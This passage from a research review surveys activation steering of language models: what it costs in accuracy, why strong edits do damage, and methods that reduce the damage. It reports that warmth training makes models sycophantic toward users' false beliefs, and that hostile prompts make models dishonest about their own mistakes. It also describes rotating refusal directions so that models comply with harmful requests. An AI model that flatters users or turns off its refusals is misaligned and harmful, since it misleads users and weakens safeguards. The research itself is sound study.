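A strength that looks safe in English may reduce relevance and fluency noticeably more in another language. Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using strengths chosen on English prompts. For most methods, the concept came through about as strongly as in English, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods and fluency fell further for 9. For the difference-of-averages method, the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

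### Large losses at a default strength

The largest losses come from Goodfire's commercial tool Auto Steer, which Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind the Performance Gap*. The user types a request such as "be funny". The tool then produces texts with and without that quality, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that best distinguish them, and sets those features to new values while the model generates text.

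The team tested 14 styles on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, always at the default strength. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer out of 5 for the requested style and for coherence.

| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
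| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

In their summary, Sprejer and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 66% with prompting to 46% with steering on the 8B model, and from 87% to 73% on the 70B model. Compared with using neither method, steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the 8B model and 12.1 points on the 70B model, which is still a very large loss.

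Prompting did not reduce accuracy, and the team judges it to be the best overall balance. However, it raised the style score by only 0.2 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the 70B model, so the 70B model may have kept its accuracy because it answered much as it would have without the prompt. The result supports prompting as a safe choice, but it is little evidence of how much accuracy is lost when a prompt does produce a strong style.

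On the 8B model, combining a prompt with steering gave a stronger style and higher accuracy than steering alone. This suggests that most of the accuracy loss came from the steering edit, because if the style were the cause, strengthening it should have lowered accuracy further. Sprejer and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the style. With Auto Steer on the 8B model, it was still about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers. It was 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones, which is no better than guessing. Answers to academic questions tend to be diplomatic already but are hardly ever funny, so the model had to change its style more to be humorous.

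Some of the lost accuracy comes from missing tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues required the model to mark its final choice with a tag and counted answers without the tag as wrong. Incoherent answers often lacked it. This makes no difference to someone relying on the answer, but if the model can still reach the right answer and only fails to finish its sentence, turning the strength down could probably fix the problem. The team tested only the default strength, so their results don't show how quickly the loss shrinks at lower settings.

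### Studies that find small losses

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes with steering strength. They built vectors for moral concerns such as care, fairness and authority, then tested 11 models on 2,000 MMLU questions while steering with these vectors. Strength is relative to the size of the activations, and negative values steer away from the concern. The table shows the changes in accuracy for five of the models, in percentage points.

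| Model | Unsteered accuracy | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 79.10% | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |

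Up to a strength of 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points of accuracy, and nine of the eleven lost less than 1. At 0.4, the largest loss was 5.20 points. Accuracy changed less in chat models than in the base models they came from. The direction of the edit sometimes mattered more than its size. For example, Qwen's base model lost 5.20 points at −0.4 but only 1.30 at +0.4. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's score stayed steady, but this isn't evidence of robustness because the model was already close to guessing without steering, at 26.45%.

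These conditions are probably close to the mildest possible. Yu and colleagues edited the activations at only the last token of the prompt and read the answer from the probabilities of the four letters, so the model never had to write anything while steered.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models forwards and backwards along three directions and tested general performance on MMLU and TriviaQA. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with the largest shifts typically below 5%.

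Their results for single models are less reassuring. Llama 2 7B lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points of accuracy on MMLU in all six steered settings. Qwen2.5-7B's results ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 12.3. Its unsteered score was only 46.1%, whereas Yu and colleagues measured 70.4% for the same model. This gap suggests a problem with how the test collected answers, which some of the edits may have partly fixed by accident. Gemma 7B stayed at 22.0%, slightly below the guessing rate. On TriviaQA, the four Qwen models had the same score to the first decimal place in every setting, which would be unlikely if the steering had affected their answers.

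The MMLU results for the remaining three models are more informative. Scores changed by at most 0.5 points in Qwen2.5-3B, 3.2 in the 14B version and 1.5 in the 32B version. This suggests that moderate steering can leave multiple-choice knowledge mostly intact, although Li and colleagues make a broader claim about general capabilities.

### Why the estimates disagree

Results differ most for Llama-3.1-8B, which two teams steered and tested on MMLU. Sprejer and colleagues found a loss of 17.8 points, while Yu and colleagues found losses of 0.6 points at a steering strength of −0.2 and 2.85 points at −0.4. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

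The strength of the default edit probably explains much of the loss. Sprejer and colleagues don't report how large the edit was compared with the model's activations, but average coherence fell by half. Anyone choosing the strength by hand would have stopped well before that. The default setting would also have failed the minimum coherence score of 75 out of 100 that Subbiah and colleagues used to tune their vectors.

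Accuracy loss also depends on the method. When Yu and colleagues replaced their ordinary vector with one built from ten sparse-autoencoder features, the loss on Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 0.2 rose from at most 0.6 points to about 3.4. The two tests used slightly different layers, so the features may not explain the whole increase. Auto Steer also works through sparse-autoencoder features.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of test and the form of the answer, and these two effects are hard to separate. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the settings that kept accuracy on three multiple-choice tests within 3 points lost about 10 points on GSM8K. Maths may be more fragile than factual recall, or writing out a solution may give a steered model more chances to make a mistake. The MMLU results are some evidence for the second explanation, because on the same kind of question the loss was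 large with written reasoning and small with a single prediction. Settling this would require applying one edit at one strength and scoring the same questions both ways. None of these studies did that, although it would take little work.

The GSM8K result is the closest match to a moderate setting on an assistant that writes its answers, because the model had to write out its solutions and the strengths had already passed a capability check. It suggests a loss of around 10 points on multi-step problems in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, with wide uncertainty. The smallest and largest losses are less relevant, because the smallest come from tests in which the model wrote nothing and the largest come from an edit so strong that it made the text hard to follow.

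### When the trait itself lowers accuracy

Accuracy can also fall because of the trait itself rather than the way a developer adds it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher report that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points when they trained five models to give warmer answers.

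In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 3,667 real messages to chatbots with their replies and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the new replies. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a formula that compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said".

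The researchers tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on a set of questions about conspiracy theories, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original versions' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The study's summary gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes particular models and harder conditions.

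The size of the accuracy loss depended on the user's message. When the message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed emotion. It fell to 5.2 points when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model. Most people who want a warm assistant probably want it for conversations in which they mention their feelings, where warmth reduced accuracy the most.

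On MMLU and GSM8K, however, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Nearly all the warm models would have stayed within a capability budget based on these two tests. This may also be why prompts for an empathetic style did not visibly reduce MMLU accuracy in the Auto Steer experiments.

To test whether fine-tuning of any kind would have made the warm models less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. (A caption in the same paper gives this range with the signs reversed.) The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and about 90% of these differences were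 statistically significant. Since the data and training settings were otherwise identical, the warm style most likely caused the extra errors.

Two further checks support this. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters versus 877, but the gap was still 7.0 points after the team adjusted for length. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors in the two models they tried, though by less and less consistently than training did. When the question contained a false belief, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B.

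It is less certain that warmth has to reduce accuracy. People who want to sound kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone, and a language model asked to rewrite thousands of replies more warmly may well have done the same. Models trained on those replies could then have learned to agree with users as well as to sound warm. Training on replies that correct the user kindly might make models warmer with less loss of accuracy.

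Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model at only one level of warmth, after two passes through the training data, so we can't tell from their results whether a slightly warmer model would make a few more mistakes or no more than before. Warmth rose most during those two passes, so testing copies of the models saved along the way would be an easy way to find out.

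## Why does strong control do damage, and what reduces it?

Researchers have two main explanations for why strong steering does damage. A large edit may push a model's activations outside the range that its later layers learned to handle, or the steered trait may overlap with other things the model represents, so that changing one changes the others. There is evidence for both, and overlap probably matters more at weak settings. Several recent methods reduce the damage, and some of the more successful ones edit only the activations that seem to need editing.

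### Separating preference from utility

A steered answer can fail because it doesn't show the trait or because it is a bad answer. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure these two problems separately, using pairs of answers that take opposite sides on the trait. For the prompt "Write a short review for this restaurant", one answer praises the food and service and the other criticises both. Preference is how the model divides probability between the two answers, and utility is how much probability they have in total. If steering makes the model write strings like "food food wonderful ???", both reviews become less probable and utility falls.

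The team assumes that an answer's probability is the chance of a valid answer times the chance that a valid answer takes that side. If $L_p$ and $L_n$ are the negative log probabilities of the positive and negative answers, the chance of a valid answer cancels out of their ratio, which gives

$$\mathrm{PrefOdds} = L_n - L_p, \qquad \mathrm{UtilOdds} = \log\frac{e^{-L_p}+e^{-L_n}}{1-e^{-L_p}-e^{-L_n}}.$$

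The table works through an invented example.

| Steering | Positive review | Negative review | PrefOdds | UtilOdds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% | 1.10 | −3.18 |
| Moderate | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.89 | −3.23 |
| Strong | 0.19% | 0.01% | 2.94 | −6.21 |

Moderate steering moves probability from the negative review to the positive one and barely changes their combined probability. Strong steering adds almost nothing to the preference but makes both reviews about 20 times less probable.

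Utility in this sense counts only the two answers in the pair, so it would fall even if steering led the model to write a third review that was just as good. It also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

### One pattern for three kinds of control

Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors with two kinds of fine-tuning: changing one layer's weights directly, and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small addition to the weights. All three fit the same formula for a layer's output:

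$$h_{i+1} = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m\,\Delta b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and bias, and $m$ is the strength. A steering vector changes only $b$, so it adds the same amount to every activation, while a change to $W$ adds an amount that depends on the input.

The team varied $m$ in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using data on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The three kinds of control gave similar curves. Preference log-odds rose roughly linearly at first, then bent and flattened. Utility was generally highest near $m = 0$, declined as $m$ moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

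### Activations outside the usual range

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to large edits moving activations outside the region that the later layers learned to process, so those layers handle them badly. This region, often called the activation manifold, is the small part of the space of possible values where ordinary text produces activations. Small edits keep activations in or near it.

To turn this into a formula, the team introduced a validity factor $D(m)$, which is 1 when the activation is in the usual region and falls towards 0 as it moves away:

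$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-k}.$$

The constant $m_0$ is the strength at which validity peaks, and $L$ and $k$ determine how fast it declines. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants. The two log-odds are then

$$\mathrm{PrefOdds} = (a\,m + c)\,D(m) + d, \qquad \mathrm{UtilOdds} = c'\,D'(m) + d',$$

where $D'$ has the same form as $D$ but its own constants. Preference gains from the push ($a\,m$) and loses from the falling validity, while utility only loses.

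Suppose $m_0 = c = d = 0$, $L = 16$, $k = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. Raising the strength from 1 to 4 nearly triples the preference log-odds, from 0.97 to 2.83, and lowers validity from 0.97 to 0.71. By this account, the trade-off is worst at high strengths, where going from 8 to 16 adds only 0.3 to the log-odds and lowers validity from 0.45 to 0.24.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely. For each model and method, the average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was at least 0.94 for preference and 0.98 for utility. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula eight, so a close fit to a smooth curve isn't surprising.

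As a harder test, the team fitted the constants on training examples and used them to predict results on test examples. For steering vectors, the average $R^2$ was between 0.53 and 0.88 for preference and between 0.78 and 0.99 for utility. For direct weight changes, the predictions often failed, with one $R^2$ as low as −12.03. A value below zero means that guessing the average would have done better. Xu and colleagues describe the curves as generalising well overall, which is fair for steering vectors but not for direct weight changes.

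Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the damage happens because activations leave their usual region. The team inferred validity from the same curves that validity is supposed to explain, and didn't measure how far the activations had moved. Any cause that gradually lowers utility would produce a similar curve.

### Damage that comes with the effect itself

Steering can make predictions worse even when a model has no later processing for it to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that gives each context a vector and converts it directly into next-token probabilities. The analysis assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Under this assumption, steering with coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results to sum to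 1. $M(z)$ measures how much more likely the token is in text that shows the concept than in text that doesn't.

Suppose the next word after "I feel" is "tired" with probability 60%, "good" with 30% and "ecstatic" with 10%, and these words have $M$ values for joy of 0, 1 and 2.

| Steering coefficient | tired | good | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
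| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

As the coefficient for joy increases, the word "good" gains probability at first and then loses it to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise to a peak and then fall in this way, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. Only the tokens most strongly linked to the concept keep gaining probability. So a moderate coefficient produces joyful text with some variety, and a very large one makes the model repeat a few words.

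The theory also predicts the cost on ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. For small coefficients, steering raises it by about

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)},$$

where the last factor is the variance of $M$ over the model's possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Halving a small coefficient therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. If steering favoured every token equally, the variance would be zero and nothing would change. The damage comes from favouring some words over others, which is also how steering works.

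Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true of a model that predicts its text perfectly, because any change can only make its predictions worse. A real model makes mistakes that a small edit might correct, so the slight MMLU gains that Yang and colleagues found at weak settings don't contradict this result.

The team proved that as the steering vector grows, a real language model's predictions at the extreme depend only on the vector and no longer on the prompt. This happens because these models rescale their activations to a standard size before converting them to probabilities, so a larger vector makes up more of the rescaled activation. When the team steered towards joy with a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

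They tested the theory on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients, as predicted. When they steered towards "evil", MMLU accuracy also fell as the coefficient increased. The share of answers showing the concept often followed the predicted S-shaped curve but sometimes dipped in the middle, partly because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise judging prompt greatly reduced this problem.

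They suggest first ruling out coefficients at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or ignores the prompt. A developer can then look for the coefficient that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping quality loss within a set limit, much like Raj's capability budget. The best coefficient also varies from prompt to prompt, which is a reason to adjust it for each input.

### Entangled concepts

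In MMLU tests by Yu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, reversing the direction of an edit could considerably change its effect on accuracy. This suggests that distance from the usual region is not the only cause of damage, because edits of equal size would then usually do similar harm. Entanglement would explain the difference, because an edit that helps an overlapping skill in one direction should hurt it in the other.

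Xu and colleagues' formula leaves out this possibility by assuming that the steering direction has almost no component along the direction for utility. Under that assumption, pushing on the trait can lower utility only by reducing validity. However, their curves sometimes show utility rising slightly under a small push. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the unsteered activation isn't always at the best point, but an overlap between the trait and the task would also explain it. The formula can fit the data under either explanation because it lets the peak of each curve shift away from zero.

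Entanglement explains the damage at large strengths less convincingly. An overlap between humour and medical knowledge could make a model steered towards humour worse at medicine, but it wouldn't make the model write broken sentences on every subject. Most plausibly, entanglement explains much of the variation between traits at moderate strengths, while the general collapse at high strengths happens because steering pushes activations far outside their usual region. Adding a random vector of the same length would help test this. If it did as much damage as the steering vector, distance from the usual region would be the main cause.

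The two causes call for different remedies. Researchers have tested three of the five methods below on questions with right answers. The evidence for the other two, SPLIT and GLP, consists of judges' scores for qualities such as fluency.

### Training the edit to keep good answers likely

SPLIT, Xu and colleagues' own method, changes how a developer trains the edit. It minimises

$$\lambda_p L_p + \lambda_n L_n + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\theta - (L_n - L_p)\big).$$

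The last term rewards a stronger preference, but only until the preference log-odds reach a margin $\theta$. The other two terms keep both answers probable, including the one that shows the opposite of the trait. Otherwise, the edit could increase the log-odds by making the unwanted answer very unlikely, even if that damaged the rest of the model's output.

In the restaurant example, a margin of 3 makes the preference term nearly equal for moderate and strong steering (0.11 and 0.06, with $\gamma = 1$). If the other two terms have weights of 1, they add up to 9.5 for moderate steering and 15.5 for strong, so training would favour moderate steering.

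On the ten general concepts, SPLIT's steering vectors for Gemma-2-9B scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the concept. Vectors from the two other training methods scored 1.70, and the difference of averages scored 1.16. The harmonic mean of the scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.65 for SPLIT and 1.56 for the better of the other training methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, these harmonic means were 1.65 and 1.64.

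This is modest evidence that SPLIT reduces damage. The combined score includes the concept score, so expressing the concept more strongly can raise it even if the writing is no better. The team used only eight test prompts per concept and didn't test factual knowledge or maths.

### Moving activations back to the usual region

A more direct remedy is to bring the activation back to its usual region after the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this with a Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model that learns what a language model's activations normally look like. Many image generators use the same kind of model to learn what pictures look like.

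The system first steers the activation as usual. It then adds random noise and has the diffusion model remove it step by step, which tends to turn an unusual activation into a more typical one. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model repair more of the damage, but it can also remove more of the intended change.

On the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction gave better combinations of concept strength and fluency than steering with sparse-autoencoder features alone. This is some of the best evidence that unusual activations cause part of the damage, because the correction specifically targets them. But a judge scored both qualities from 0 to 2, and a typical activation can still lead to a false answer. For example, if an edit for warmth moves the model towards ordinary, fluent agreement with the user, GLP would not be expected to correct it.

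*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to a model of protein sequences. In text models, the learned flow in Persona Dosing may avoid some of the damage in a related way, because it recomputes its direction as the activation moves.

### Rotating instead of adding

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the model's activations instead of adding a steering vector to them. Many current models normalise their activations before each processing step, so adding a very long steering vector makes everything else in the activation smaller by comparison. A rotation can change the trait without this side effect.

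The method uses a plane whose first axis is the direction for the trait and whose second axis captures how the estimate of that direction varies between layers. It rotates the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle, without changing its length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

For example, suppose the part in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the rest of the activation has length 12, for a total length of 13. Adding 50 along the trait direction raises the total to about 54.5. After normalisation, the rest shrinks from 92% of the activation's length to 22%. Rotating the part in the plane to point along the trait direction instead gives (5, 0), and the rest stays at 92%.

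Vu and Nguyen used this to control refusal in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried angles from 0° to 360° in steps of 10°. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again, often with evasive answers in between. The angle has a fixed range, which makes it easier to search than a coefficient with no upper limit, but it still needs a calibration curve.

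The team checked accuracy on short versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Scores mostly stayed near those of the unsteered models around the whole circle, and were sometimes higher. Each short benchmark has only 100 questions, so the test could easily miss a loss of a few points.

The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell on all the benchmarks between about 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference from other features in the same plane, which they think affects small models more. The rotation doesn't change the activation's length, so length can't explain the drop. This favours entanglement as the explanation, although an activation of normal length can still point in an unusual direction.

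Rotation also works better when it is applied only to activations that already point towards the trait, as in the adaptive version that produced the accuracy results. When the team rotated every activation, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, and Llama-3.2-3B answered English prompts with refusals in several languages. The adaptive version kept the text's perplexity much closer to normal.

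### Editing only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested selective steering on larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used hostile system prompts to make the models dishonest about their own mistakes or dismissive towards distressed users, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering.

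They trained a simple classifier to distinguish good answers from bad ones by their activations. This gives a steering direction and a boundary along it. The team compared three ways of using them:

- fixed steering adds the same vector to every token's activation
- target steering moves each activation that is below the boundary to a set point on the good side, and leaves the others alone
- mirror steering also edits only activations below the boundary, but moves each one by a multiple of its distance from the boundary

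Suppose the boundary is at 2, the set point is at 5, and three tokens have activations of −1, 1.5 and 4. Adding a fixed 3 gives 2, 4.5 and 7. Target steering gives 5, 5 and 4. Mirror steering, with the multiple set to 2 so that it reflects activations below the boundary to the other side, gives 5, 2.5 and 4. Mirror steering therefore makes a large change to the token far below the boundary and a small change to the one just below it.

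The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. A judge scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100 under the hostile prompts, and the MMLU columns show percentage accuracy while the model was steered for each trait.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
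| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Mirror steering preserved accuracy best, losing 3.3 points when restoring honesty and almost none when restoring compassion. But it also restored less of each trait than fixed steering did, by 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. Some of its accuracy advantage may therefore come from weaker control, especially for honesty.

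Target steering lowered MMLU scores by 16 points when the trait was honesty, more than fixed steering did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to its effect on neutral text. Exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, but in Llama their activations tend to fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the system corrected them. Target steering moved every activation it corrected to a point 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. (That standard deviation describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.) Mirror steering barely moved activations just below the boundary.

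So a selective method works only as well as its rule for deciding what to edit. Including neutral text when setting the boundary might prevent much of this loss. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering for honesty didn't reduce general capabilities, but it raised honesty to only 66, compared with 80 for fixed steering.

Selective editing also helped in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-token sequences within each of Llama's answers rose from about 4% to 18% with fixed steering but stayed stable with mirror steering. None of the methods measurably slowed the model down.

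### Choosing individual neurons

Even when a token needs correcting, most of the numbers in its activation may not need to change. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to decide which of these numbers, here called neurons, to edit. The first selects only neurons whose values reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behaviour. The second allows an edit only if the neuron's current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour. If a neuron averages 1 in toxic text and 3 in clean text, with equal spread, the system edits it at 1.4 but not at 2.5.

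In principle, these checks reduce both kinds of damage. Smaller edits keep the activation closer to its usual region, and skipping unrelated neurons limits the effect on other concepts. The checks work on top of methods that decide which tokens to steer, such as DSAS, which adjusts the strength according to how much of the unwanted behaviour it detects.

The team compared methods under fixed limits on capability loss, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the probability of the correct MMLU answer to fall by at most 3% of its original value. Within these limits, DSAS cut Gemma-3-4B's share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS cut it to 0.48%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and to 2.32% with both. Most of the improvement came from checking each neuron's current value.

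GAPS improved MMLU results in only some cases. At the same level of toxicity, it kept Gemma's results noticeably higher than DSAS alone did, but it made little difference for Qwen. When the task was to stop the models mentioning a concept such as football, GAPS helped Qwen but not Gemma. MMLU also required only a single prediction, so the results are weak evidence of whether GAPS protects long written solutions, where earlier studies found larger losses.

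GAPS is designed to remove an unwanted behaviour, so its checks compare only two states, toxic and clean. Making a tutor moderately warm requires a third reference point between cold and gushing, and edits that can either raise or lower warmth to reach it. The same checks could probably work for this if the developer had examples written at the requested level.

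## Does precision cost accuracy, apart from strength?

Most of the accuracy losses described so far come from the strength of the setting. Requiring answers to land close to the requested degree may separately reduce accuracy. In theory it doesn't have to, although it does take more computation. Very few experiments have tested this, and the most informative ones control the length of an answer rather than its tone.

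### The smallest change that meets a target

Suppose a developer accepts only answers in a set $A$, such as those that a judge scores between 38 and 42 for formality. One way to get them is to sample from the unmodified model and discard everything outside $A$. If $p$ is the model's own distribution over answers and $P(A)$ is the probability that an answer falls in $A$, the remaining answers follow the distribution

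$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P(A)} \quad \text{for } y \in A.$$

The ratio of $q$ to $p$ is $1/P(A)$ for every accepted answer, so the KL divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y \in A} q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = -\ln P(A).$$

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat the filtered distribution as the ideal, because every other distribution that always meets the constraint is further from the original model. Filtering doesn't change the relative probabilities of the accepted answers, so accuracy after filtering is the accuracy the model already had on those answers.

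In this invented example, a model answers a set of similar questions at five levels of formality. Levels 1 to 5 make up 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of its answers, and their accuracies are 70%, 75%, 78%, 75% and 60%. The table shows the effect of accepting only some levels.

| Accepted levels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Samples per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.2% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 76.5% | 0.22 | 1.25 |
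| 3 only | 78% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 70% | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 5 only | 60% | 2.30 | 10 |

Narrowing the range from levels 2–4 to level 3 raises accuracy by 1.5 points. Narrowing it from levels 4–5 to level 5 lowers accuracy by 10 points, but it also raises the average level from 4.3 to 5, so the drop comes from asking for a more extreme level rather than from narrowing the range. The KL divergence rises in both cases, so a larger divergence doesn't mean worse answers.

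The assumption that accuracy peaks in the middle is realistic for at least one property, answer length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, for a fixed question and model, very short and very long answers are less often correct than those in between.

In this ideal case, greater precision requires more computation. The developer needs about $1/P(A)$ samples for each accepted answer, and halving a narrow tolerance roughly doubles that number, which can get very large. When Kim and colleagues required a short text from Gemma-2B to contain the word "amazing", about one sample in 435 qualified. They also asked a version of GPT-2 to continue stories with a sad opening and required the last sentence to score above 0.98 for positive sentiment. About one sample in 200 met that requirement.

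### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

The invented example assumes the questions are alike. When they aren't, a table of accuracy by level can be very misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model can answer briefly or at length. It answers 90% of the easy questions briefly, and its accuracy on easy questions is 95% at either length. It answers 10% of the hard questions briefly, and its accuracy on hard questions is 20% when it answers briefly and 60% when it answers at length.

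Requiring a brief answer to every question lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 57.5%, even though 87.5% of the brief answers the model gives without that requirement are correct. Nearly all of those answers are to easy questions. Brief answers are common overall but rare on hard questions, where they are often wrong. A precise target can therefore reduce accuracy by preventing the model from treating different questions differently.

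Filtering is often too slow, so developers train or prompt the model to hit the target instead. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some models and constraints, no language model of the usual kind can reproduce the ideal distribution exactly. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. A prompt asking for the word "amazing" greatly increased the share of texts that met the constraint. But even after filtering, these texts were less varied than texts from the ideal distribution and tended to use the word near the beginning, which the constraint didn't require.

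Their own method, GUARD, trains the model towards the ideal distribution and then filters what it writes. This raised the share of accepted texts to 41.6% while keeping them close to the ideal. The team measured this closeness, not accuracy, but the results show that two methods that meet the same target can produce quite different texts.

Errors in the score also limit useful precision. If a judge's scores for equally formal texts vary by 5 points, accepting only scores from 39 to 41 mostly selects texts based on the judge's errors. The developer must generate more samples and gets almost no extra control.

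### Every answer or just the average

The points above concern single answers, but most of the control methods in earlier sections aim for an average over many answers. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call a requirement pointwise if every text has to meet it and distributional if it applies to the texts as a group. In one of their examples, every text has to be about sport (pointwise) and half have to mention a female character (distributional).

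For a pointwise requirement, the smallest change is the filter described above. For a required average, it is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\lambda \phi(y)},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the score of an answer and $\lambda$ is the number that gives the right average. Reward weights and blended predictions change a model's probabilities in much the same way, so those dials shift the average and leave single answers spread out around it.

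Requiring an average level and requiring an exact level can affect accuracy differently. Suppose a user of the invented five-level model wants level 4. Raising the average from 3 to 4 requires multiplying the odds of each level relative to the one below it by about 2.47. The five levels then make up 1%, 5%, 25%, 31% and 38% of the answers, so fewer than a third are at level 4, and accuracy is 70%. Accepting only level 4 gives an accuracy of 75%. The KL divergence is 0.43 for the average and 1.61 for the exact level. The stricter requirement therefore changes the model more, but in this example its answers are more accurate because it avoids level 5, where this model is least accurate.

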